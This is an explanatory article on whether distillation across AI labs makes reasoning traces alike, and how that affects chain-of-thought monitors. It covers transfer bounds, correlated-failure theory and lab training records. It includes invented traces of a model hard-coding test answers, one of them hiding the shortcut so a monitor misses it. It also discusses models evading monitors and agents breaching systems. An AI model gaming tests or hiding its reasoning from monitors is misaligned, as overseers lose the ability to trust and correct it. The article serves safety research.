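# Reasoning-format monoculture across AI labs and its effect on chain-of-thought monitoring

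## Reasoning traces, distillation and monitors

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers a question or takes an action. Traces matter for AI safety because a second program can read them and raise an alarm when a model writes that it intends to cheat. They also have commercial value because a developer can train a cheaper model on the traces of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. If many laboratories train on traces from the same few models, their models may come to reason in much the same words, and it is not obvious whether that would help or hurt monitoring.

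### What a trace looks like

A reasoning model starts as a base model, which is a pretrained network. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) outlines the two stages of training that usually follow. The model first imitates example traces with correct answers, and so learns to reason in a set format. Developers call an early round of this imitation a cold start when reinforcement learning follows it. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces and receives a reward when they end in success. The reward depends little on what the trace contains. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, received its reward for correct answers and correct output format.

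Suppose a programmer asks such a model for a function that counts the days between two dates, and supplies two tests that the function must pass. An invented trace from Model A might read:

> Okay, I need a function that counts the days between two dates. Let me add up the month lengths. For 1 January to 1 March 2024 that gives 59, but the test expects 60. Wait, 2024 is a leap year. Handling leap years properly will take a while, and there are only two tests. I can just return 60 for the first pair and 366 for the second. Let me check: both tests pass.

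Model A then submits code that returns those two numbers and doesn't work for any other dates. This is reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, built a training environment where a model can cheat in the same way. The model sees two unit tests, and a hidden third test checks whether its code is general.

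### How a monitor reads it

The generator is the model that writes the trace. A monitor is a model or classifier that reads the trace to detect a specified kind of behaviour. Anwar and colleagues define it formally as a mapping from a prompt and a trace to a probability for each possible label, such as "hard-codes the tests" or "does not". The label describes the generator's output, which this type of monitor is not given and has to predict from the prompt and trace.

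*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small monitor fine-tuned from an open model. The user states what to look for and what would count as a yes or a no. The monitor takes that statement, the context of the task and the trace, and returns "Applied" or "Not Applied". A behaviour counts as applied only if it shapes the reasoning or the action, not if the trace merely mentions it. If such a monitor were given the question "Does the model write code that fits only the tests it can see?", it should return "Applied" for Model A's trace. If Model A had considered the shortcut but written the leap-year rule anyway, the right verdict would be "Not Applied".

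To score a monitor, Yan and colleagues multiply the share of traces with the target behaviour that it flags by the share of traces without it that it clears. This product is called g-mean². A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags 80 percent of the first group and clears 90 percent of the second scores 0.72. Scores vary widely with the behaviour, so a claim that a monitor works needs to specify which behaviour it detects. On narrowly worded questions, OwlSight scored 0.93 for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and 0.18 for reward hacking.

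In deployment, the monitor is often given more than the trace. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, one frontier AI agent typically reviews both the actions and the reasoning text of another.

### What distillation trains

In distillation a teacher model writes traces and answers for a set of questions, and a student model learns to reproduce them. DeepSeek made a well-known family of students this way from its model R1. For a single teacher trace, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, write the training loss in this form:

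$$\ell(\theta, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ is the teacher's trace, a sequence of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words). $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the teacher's next token given the question and the teacher's preceding tokens. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss, which means raising the probabilities of the teacher's tokens. If the teacher's next token is "Wait" and the student assigns it a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.11.

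The formula has no term for the teacher's internal computation, so a student that produces the teacher's words through a different computation gets the same loss as one that repeats the teacher's. Nor does it check whether the trace explains the answer. It also weights every token equally, so filler counts as much as the step that is crucial to a solution. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) object to this equal weighting in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*.

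Some datasets weaken the link between text and computation before training starts. For one experiment in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), the researchers gave the teacher, GPT-5-mini, each question and its correct answer, and asked for a summary of the steps that lead to that answer. The prompt specified the tags around the steps and required the teacher to begin with "Okay, ". This produced usable traces for 2,408 of 2,674 examples. A student trained on this dataset learns markup and an opening word that the researchers chose, and explanations that the teacher wrote after being given the answer.

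Training on reasoning traces can teach a model to answer correctly while writing invalid reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch on synthetic school mathematics, where a program can check every step. Models that learned from traces belonging to unrelated problems still answered 82 percent of problems of familiar length correctly, without ever writing a valid trace. On longer problems they did little better than a program that always answers zero. Lightly shuffling the words in the training traces barely affected accuracy. At the hardest level, that model scored 60 percent, against 58 for one that learned from clean traces, and again none of its traces passed the check. These are toy models, and a problem generator rather than a teacher model wrote their training traces, so the same may not happen when a laboratory distils a large model.

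For real students the evidence is mixed. Hu and colleagues compared R1 with six of its distilled students on how closely the length of a trace tracks the time people need for the same problem. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for the students, and 0.53 for the students' starting models. Length is a crude feature, but the students learned to write long traces without learning to match length to the problem as well as the teacher did. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives partial evidence the other way. After a small Llama model was trained on a teacher's traces, it concentrated its attention on more of the same sentences as the teacher did, with agreement up by 0.04 to 0.08 on each of four scores. Both models were reading the teacher's text, so the result concerns how a student reads a trace, and only indirectly how it writes one. Some of the teacher's processing may well transfer along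 with the words, though the training loss does not require it.

### Four things that can converge

"Similar reasoning" can mean at least four things:

- Format is the markup that sets the trace apart from the answer, such as tags, a channel or a separate data field.
- Style is the wording: vocabulary, stock phrases, sentence form and language.
- Structure is the order and mix of steps, such as planning, trying, checking and backtracking.
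- Omissions are the things that influenced the answer and do not appear in the trace.

Now let Model B, from another laboratory, do the date task. It puts its trace in the same tags as Model A and writes:

> Okay, I need a function that counts the days between two dates. Let me add up the month lengths. For 1 January to 1 March 2024 that gives 59, but the test expects 60. Wait, 2024 is a leap year, so February has 29 days. That makes 60 for the first pair and 366 for the second. Let me check. Both tests pass.

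Model B submits the same worthless code as Model A. Their traces have the same format and nearly the same style, and both go through an attempt, a mismatch, a correction and a check. Model B's trace omits only the decision to return fixed numbers, so a monitor that reads just the trace would wrongly return Not Applied. Two models can also leave out the same information when their traces look completely different. For example, one might reason in terse Chinese notes and the other in chatty English, with neither mentioning the shortcut.

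Real traces have such gaps. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, added a false expert endorsement of a wrong option to factual questions. In a selected set of cases, 73 percent of the traces mentioned the endorsement and the rest did not. Li and colleagues also warn that many providers show users only a summary of the trace, which may drop hedges and backtracking. Summaries could therefore make two models' traces look more alike in structure than they are.

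A stronger monitor helps little when a reasoning trace leaves out what the monitor needs to see. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares a weak monitor, gpt-4.1-mini, with the much stronger gpt-5.6-luna on models that had learned to exploit faulty rewards. The stronger monitor gained only 0.09 and 0.12 on average on two versions of the g-mean² score. It did better on coding, where some traces contained a draft solution that it could check, but no better on a task judged by a language model.

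### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how accurately a trace reports what led to the answer. Monitorability is how well a given monitor can detect a given behaviour from the trace. Some writers define monitorability more broadly. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), for example, includes evidence from actions and outputs. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes how each is usually measured. To measure faithfulness, researchers show a predictor the model's answer and trace for one question, have it guess the model's answer to a slightly altered question, and record how much the trace improved the guess. To measure monitorability, they plant something that changes the model's answer and see whether a monitor can detect the influence from the trace alone.

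*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists several ways a trace can be unfaithful: it can justify an answer after the fact, merely give the model room to compute while its words report something else, or contain hidden codes. A monitor can still be right in any of these cases. If Model A had chosen to return fixed numbers before it started writing, and had made up the remark about leap years taking a while, its trace would be unfaithful but the monitor's verdict would still be correct.

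A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models some code, another model's analysis of its security, and the reference answer. Human reviewers had judged 34 of the analyses incorrect, but the jury judged only 4 of those incorrect. One analysis claimed that null characters embedded in a string would cause a buffer overflow. All three models accepted this, although the functions in question all stop at the same null character, so no overflow can occur. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other moderately well, but the jury agreed only slightly with either of them.

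Anwar and colleagues attribute a practical monitor's shortfall from an ideal one to an information gap and elicitation error. An information gap occurs when the monitor misjudges how a particular generator's text leads to its output. Elicitation error occurs when the monitor would misjudge the behaviour even if it could see the full output. The information gap shrinks when the monitor is a good model of the generator, and vanishes if the generator monitors itself. Reducing elicitation error requires a more capable monitor or a clearer question. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two for current models.

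### The case for monitoring, and why it is fragile

The best-known argument for reading traces comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information flows from earlier layers to later ones and can return to the earlier layers only through the text the model writes. The paper argues that a long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which acts as working memory. People can read the trace by default because models first learn from human language. If the most serious misbehaviour requires difficult planning, some of that planning should appear in the trace.

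Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They distinguish it from the propensity to do so, since models often write down plans they could have carried out silently, including phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". Such phrases also deserve to be taken seriously because reinforcement learning does not directly train a trace to look harmless when the reward depends only on results. If a monitor flags a response, a developer can block it, substitute a safer action or send the case for closer review. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yan and colleagues cite OpenAI's later analysis that a trace monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

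The opportunity is fragile, according to the paper, because it depends on how developers currently train models. More reinforcement learning could make traces less readable. Developers might grade traces directly, for length or tone, and teach models to write whatever scores well. Training on final answers could also change the trace, since the same weights produce both. Models with new architectures could reason in internal states and write little or nothing. Even without these changes, monitors could miss harmful behavior. Hard tasks force models to write out some of their reasoning, but the incriminating part may not appear in the trace, and some harmful acts need little reasoning.

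Distillation belongs close to direct grading, though that list does not name it. It trains every token of a trace to match a target, so the argument that nobody shaped the text no longer fully applies. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that training on model-generated data can increase a model's ability to control what its trace contains. They treat that ability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, and expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Other recent measurements are consistent with that expectation. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's finding of "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that monitors depend on are weakening, some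 faster than they had anticipated.

### Two expectations about likeness

If the reasoning traces of different labs' models have grown alike, monitoring might become easier. A monitor tuned on one generator learns its stock phrases and the points where it tends to state a plan. Text from other generators that write the same way would be familiar to the monitor, so its information gap should be small for all of them. Monitor transfer is a monitor's performance on generators it was not built or tuned for. Good transfer would let one well-tested monitor serve many models, including those of developers with no monitoring team.

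The rival expectation is that monitors will fail on many models at once. Generators with a common teacher may leave out the same things or describe the same misconduct in the same innocuous words. This would create a correlated blind spot, a kind of case that goes undetected across several generators or monitors more often than it would if errors were independent. A second monitor would then improve safety less than its separate test scores suggest.

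Both can be true, since transfer depends mostly on format, style and structure, while the worst blind spots come from omissions. Suppose ten more laboratories distil their models from Model A, and the students copy its habit of disclosing the date trick as well as its phrasing. One monitor then catches the trick in all ten. If the laboratories distil from Model B instead and the students copy its omission, the traces are just as easy to read, but the same monitor misses the trick every time.

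## What theory predicts about shared monitors and shared failures

Using one model's monitor on another model is an example of domain adaptation, in which a classifier trained on one kind of data has to judge another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter that learned from one group's email and now has to serve a new user. The worry about shared blind spots has a precedent in software engineering, where researchers in the 1980s asked whether programs written by separate teams would fail on the same inputs. Neither literature deals with reasoning traces, but the mathematics applies once its terms are matched to the parts of the monitoring problem.

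### When a monitor should transfer

Take Model A's traces as the familiar kind and Model B's as the new kind. Let $\varepsilon_A(h)$ and $\varepsilon_B(h)$ be the shares of each model's traces that a monitor $h$ labels wrongly. Leaving aside a correction for finite samples, Ben-David and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon_B(h) \le \varepsilon_A(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(A,B) + \lambda$$

The first term on the right is the monitor's error on the model whose traces it was trained on. The second contains $d(A,B)$, a distance between the two kinds of trace. It depends on how often two monitors from the class under consideration, such as all fine-tuned versions of one small model, disagree with each other on A's traces and on B's. The distance is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair, so a difference in wording that never changes a monitor's verdict adds nothing to it. The last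 term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of error rates on A and B that any single monitor in the class can achieve.

Suppose a monitor errs on 4 percent of A's traces, half the distance is 3 percentage points, and the best joint monitor errs on 1 percent of each model's traces. The monitor will then err on at most 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 percent of B's traces.

The bound follows from combining three inequalities. On B's traces, $h$'s error rate is at most the best joint monitor's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on B exceeds their disagreement rate on A by at most half the distance. On A, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates.

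The bound is only an upper limit, so a large value on the right-hand side doesn't mean that transfer will fail. For a monitor with billions of parameters, the limit is also too high to be a useful numerical estimate, because the correction for finite samples grows with the flexibility of the monitor class. The bound also treats all errors alike, so if a model cheats in 1 percent of its traces, a monitor that misses every instance can have an error rate of just 1 percent. The bound is still useful for separating the reasons a monitor might fail on a new model.

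Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate the distance between A's and B's traces without knowing which ones contain misbehaviour. The method is to train a classifier to tell A's traces from B's and measure its error. If the classifier does no better than chance, the distance is near zero. A student that has picked up its teacher's markup, openings and habit of writing "Wait" will be harder to tell from the teacher. This reduces the distance and so improves the guarantee for a shared monitor, provided that $\lambda$ stays the same.

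$\lambda$ can rise even as the distance between two models' traces falls. Suppose Model B at first writes terse notes in its own style and always mentions a shortcut when it takes one. Its traces are far from Model A's, but one monitor could learn both styles and make no errors, so $\lambda$ is zero. Model B then trains on Model A's traces until the two models' texts are indistinguishable and the distance is zero. A tenth of each model's traces now consist of the same passage about correcting for a leap year and checking the tests. After writing it, Model A always submits a general function, while Model B always takes a shortcut and submits fixed numbers. A monitor that clears the passage is wrong on a tenth of B's traces, and one that flags it is wrong on a tenth of A's, so $\lambda$ has risen to 10 percent. A monitor that makes no errors on A would miss all of these shortcuts on B.

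Telling the monitor which model wrote the trace would solve this problem. But if Model B submitted fixed numbers only half the time after writing the passage, even a monitor built for B alone would err on 5 percent of B's traces.

Another bound in the same paper replaces $\lambda$ with a more direct measure, which is how often the correct label for the same text differs between the two domains. Ben-David and colleagues expect this difference to be small in practice. That is reasonable for spam, since people mostly agree on what spam is. For distilled models, this assumption is the main uncertainty, because a student can copy a phrase that accompanies honest work in its teacher without copying the work.

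### When two systems miss the same case

The theory of shared failure began with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, every version runs on each input, and the majority output is used. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why the versions would fail together more often than the method's advocates hoped, even if the teams never communicate. The advocates had hoped that failure rates would multiply, so that two programs that each fail once in a thousand inputs would fail together once in a million.

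Their model depends on how difficulty varies from input to input. For monitoring, let a system be a generator together with its monitor, and let a case $x$ be a task on which the generator misbehaves. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a system chosen at random from some population, such as all those that laboratories might build with current methods, misses case $x$. Two systems chosen independently both miss that case with probability $m(x)^2$. Averaging over cases gives

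$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[m(X)^2] = \big(E[m(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(m(X)\big)$$

The squared mean is what independence would predict. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose 20 percent of cases are hard and the rest are easy, and each of two systems independently misses a hard case with a probability of 45 percent and an easy case with a probability of 1.25 percent. Each system's average miss rate is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.0125, or 10 percent. The two systems both miss 0.2 × 0.45² + 0.8 × 0.0125², or about 4.1 percent, of cases, rather than the 1 percent given by multiplying their average miss rates. If the first system has missed a case, the case is nine times as likely to be hard as easy, so the second system's chance of missing it rises from 10 percent to about 41 percent.

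The same average can hide very different risks:

| Where the misses fall | Average miss rate | Variance of m | Both systems miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all cases | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 45% on a fifth of cases, 1.25% on the rest | 10% | 0.031 | 4.1% |
| Always on a tenth of cases, never on the rest | 10% | 0.090 | 10.0% |

In the bottom row a second system is worthless, although its own test score is as good as in the top row.

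The two systems' failures can be correlated even if the systems have only the cases in common. Some kinds of cheating take few steps, so the model has little to write down, and every laboratory's monitor may struggle with them. A correlation between two laboratories' misses therefore doesn't show that their models inherited anything. A common teacher would add to the correlation if its students copied what it discloses and omits. This copying would push $m(x)$ towards 0 or 1 among the students and move the population from the middle row of the table towards the bottom row.

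The damage also depends on how the monitors are combined. If an alarm from any one monitor is enough to stop an action, adding a monitor can't increase the number of misses, though it will add false alarms. Majority voting is riskier because adding monitors can increase misses on hard cases. If 60 percent of monitors miss a case, a majority vote of three will miss it 65 percent of the time, and a vote of five 68 percent. Eckhardt and Lee give examples in which a voting system is worse than a single program for this reason. In a milder example, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable, reaching that rate takes seventeen.

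### Systems with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee draw both systems from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each come from its own, as when two teams have to use different programming languages or test methods. In the form given by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, a covariance replaces the variance:

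$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[m_A(X)]\,E[m_B(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(m_A(X), m_B(X)\big)$$

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both systems, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If the numbers in the worked example stay the same but a different fifth of the cases is hard for each system, each system still misses 10 percent of cases. Both systems miss the same case only 0.23 percent of the time, less than a quarter of the rate that independence would predict.

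This is the theoretical case for pairing a trace monitor with one that looks only at actions, or for using models that learned from different teachers. Littlewood and colleagues caution against counting on a negative covariance, which they think nobody could justify assuming for a real application. The published examples they cite include one positive correlation, from ordinary programs, and one negative correlation, from a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. They also point out that if system B is different from A but much less reliable, the pair may do worse than two systems of type A.

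Another difficulty was that nobody could measure $m(x)$ for a new software project, because that would take many independently written versions of the same program. Language models make part of this easy, since a researcher can have one model attempt the same task a hundred times and count how often the monitor misses its misbehaviour. But the results describe only that model, and a claim about laboratories in general still needs models from many laboratories.

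### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to use simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each also had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of 241 output values differed from a reference program's.

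Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher.

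The common failures involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one considered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest, as one would expect if difficulty varies as Eckhardt and Lee describe.

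The result drew fierce criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics called the programming process casual, the problem too small to allow much diversity, and the testing inadequate. In the critics' own study, six teams each used a different language, and only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, treats diversity requirements and rules for isolating the teams as part of N-version programming.

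Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The six-language study reported no failure rates, so it could not show whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. Knight and Leveson compare five experiments. Only their own and a NASA study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had worked on, tested independence statistically, and both rejected it. Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on independence. The critics also made a broader claim, that the way teams work affects how much their failures overlap. This fits Littlewood and Miller's model, but Knight and Leveson's experiment did not test it.

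Redundancy still helped on average in the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues report that the three-program voting systems that could be built from the 27 programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as a single program. However, some of the trios were less reliable than some of the single programs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the same specification to five coding-agent systems, running 23 models between them, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the screening. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, against 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

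Agents from different vendors made the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs measured the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different agent systems and 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same system, so changing vendor helped only a little.

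Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting a single bad program that had failed 10,469 times. Voting did not remove the shared mistake, and the worst trios still failed 419 times. The experiment used one small, geometry-heavy problem, with only one program for each combination of agent, model and language. Even so, it shows that models from competing companies can make the same mistake, and that voting among them won't correct it.

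### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a uniform crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can lower the average quality of decisions even when no shock disrupts the shared algorithm.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a more accurate ranking from an algorithm. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. The firms' own evaluators make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. If both use it, the second firm gets the algorithm's second-ranked candidate, without the benefit of an independent ranking of those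 who remain.

The proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm must do better on average when the rival that hires before it uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, there is an algorithm that is more accurate than the private evaluators and that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, but using it leaves both firms worse off than if they had kept their own evaluators.

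Monitoring lacks the competition that drives this result. When one laboratory catches its model cheating, other laboratories still have just as much cheating to catch. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a more accurate shared monitor to lower the average detection rate. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

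The harm to individuals is a closer parallel. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that an applicant whom a shared algorithm ranks low may be shut out of the whole market. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) examines whether monoculture leads to such uniform outcomes. In monitoring, the equivalent would be a kind of misconduct that every laboratory's monitor fails to flag. But Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that everyone who uses the algorithm gets the same ranking. That assumption doesn't hold for laboratories that share a monitor or a teacher, because they run the monitor on different models' traces, and students don't reproduce their teacher's traces word for word. The laboratories' failures could overlap a great deal or hardly at all.

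### What an experiment has to measure

A researcher testing transfer needs to measure the monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate separately on each model, because a combined error rate can hide misses of rare behaviour. Training a classifier to tell the two models' traces apart gives an estimate of the distance between them. Estimating $\lambda$ takes more work, because it requires training a monitor on labelled traces from both models and testing it on new ones. This estimate is likely to be too high, since a better joint monitor may exist.

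The labels have to come from what the models did, such as whether their code passed a hidden test. A judge who labels traces by reading them will tend to give the same text the same label, whichever model wrote it. The data would then miss cases where models write the same words but behave differently, and $\lambda$ would look smaller than it is.

To test for shared failure, a researcher has to give every system the same cases and record each result, because total scores don show which misses overlap. The researcher can then measure shared failure as the joint miss rate minus the product of the separate miss rates. Measuring this difference well takes many cases. With 100 cases, the worked example predicts about four joint misses, compared with one under independence, and chance could obscure a difference that small. With 1,000 cases, it predicts 41 joint misses, compared with 10 under independence.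 When comparing two generators, the researcher can count only tasks on which both misbehave, and there may be few of them.

A positive result would not show that distillation is responsible, since hard cases alone can produce the same result. To test for distillation, the researcher has to know which models learned from whose traces, then compare pairs of models that have a common teacher with pairs that don't, using the same cases and models with similar miss rates. If the overlap is no greater among pairs with a common teacher, the blind spot probably comes from the tasks or from something else that all the models share.

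## Records of which labs trained on whose reasoning

Some developers have published which models' reasoning traces they trained on. For other models, there are only accusations by competitors and governments. The developers of the leading closed models publish little about the sources of their training text.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-documented family began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 together with six smaller models that it had taught to reason. According to its paper on R1, DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 answer each question several times, kept the correct answers, and threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions. It then trained four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama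 models to imitate all 800,000 samples, without using reinforcement learning.

Before its last round of reinforcement learning, R1 was trained on the same 800,000 samples as the six models, so any likeness among the seven could come from DeepSeek's filter as well as from R1's own tendencies. DeepSeek's staff, for example, chose to favor samples in one language with short paragraphs.

R1's licence lets anyone train other models on its output. But DeepSeek did not publish the 800,000 samples, so other groups had to collect their own traces.

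### Open datasets of traces

Two of the best-known open collections of reasoning traces are s1, which Muennighoff and colleagues released in January 2025, and OpenThoughts, a larger project by Guha and colleagues. The s1 team picked 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 and collected one trace for each from a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They later replaced these with R1 traces for the same questions. OpenThoughts began with R1, then compared possible teachers and switched to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. QwQ-32B had lower benchmark scores than R1, but models trained on its traces performed better.

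| Student | Starting model | Teacher | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six R1 students | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | about 800,000 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 |
| s1.1 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 |
| First OpenThinker models | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 114,000 |
| OpenThinker3 | Qwen2.5 | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million |

Qwen2.5 appears in every row. If two of these students reason alike, the cause may be their teacher or the pretrained model they both started from. Two comparisons in the table help separate these causes. s1 and s1.1 share a starting model and questions but have different teachers. R1's Llama and Qwen students share a teacher and training data but have different starting models.

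Larger companies have also used R1. Nvidia trained its Llama Nemotron models, which start from Meta's Llama, partly on R1's traces, according to its technical report. A developer can also acquire another model's reasoning habits more directly, by continuing to train the finished model itself. The American company Cognition trained its coding model SWE-1.7 from Kimi K2.7, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) in *SWE-1.7*. Kimi K2.7 had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so SWE-1.7 started with whatever reasoning habits Kimi had, including any that Moonshot had taken from other models.

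### How a common recipe could produce likeness

Models can also become similar without copying, because their developers use similar methods. The published training recipes of R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.5, MiniMax-M1, Llama Nemotron and Kimi K2 have much in common. All six are open-weight models from 2025, which anyone can download and run.

Nearly all the recipes begin with a cold start, which means fine-tuning the model on long example traces. Developers then apply reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Most then train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Kimi K2 is the main exception, because Moonshot penalised length so heavily that the model's reasoning runs to a paragraph at most.

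Developers also commonly push models towards readable reasoning, at different stages of training. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, and in R1's last stage the reward model that judged harmlessness was given the trace as well as the answer. Alibaba filtered Qwen3's cold-start traces, removing those that were incomprehensible, showed signs of guesswork or reached a different conclusion from the final answer. MiniMax trained M1's traces against a reward model that favoured long ones, and had to recalibrate that reward model repeatedly during training. Several other reports don't make clear whether the reward models were given the traces.

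Filters of this kind can make the reasoning of two unrelated models more similar. Suppose that 60 percent of one laboratory's raw traces contain an explicit check of the answer, compared with 30 percent at another. Both laboratories use a filter that keeps 60 percent of traces with a check and 20 percent of those without, because checked answers are more often correct. Each then trains its model to reproduce the traces that passed, and repeats the process. Every round triples the odds that a trace contains a check. After three rounds the shares are about 98 and 92 percent, so the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to about 6, even though neither laboratory has seen the other's text.

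The same process can spread omissions. In the date task, Model A writes that it will return fixed numbers, Model B does so without comment, and both pass the visible tests. If a laboratory's filter removes traces that look dishonest, it discards Model A's example and keeps Model B's, so the next model learns to cheat silently. Several laboratories could create the same blind spot while trying to make their models' reasoning cleaner. None of the six recipes reports a test for this.

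These recipes describe models that their makers have since replaced, and closed labs have not published anything as detailed. The recipes do show that a common method existed in 2025, so common ancestry is only one of several possible explanations for similar reasoning across models.

### The allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on the output of its Claude models without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 more accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP.

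In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also warned American companies about Chinese distillation campaigns. They call distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government likely knew about it. The table combines their claims with Anthropic's counts, all of which are allegations.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Teachers, according to the agencies | Student models named |
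|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Claude, Gemini | M2 |
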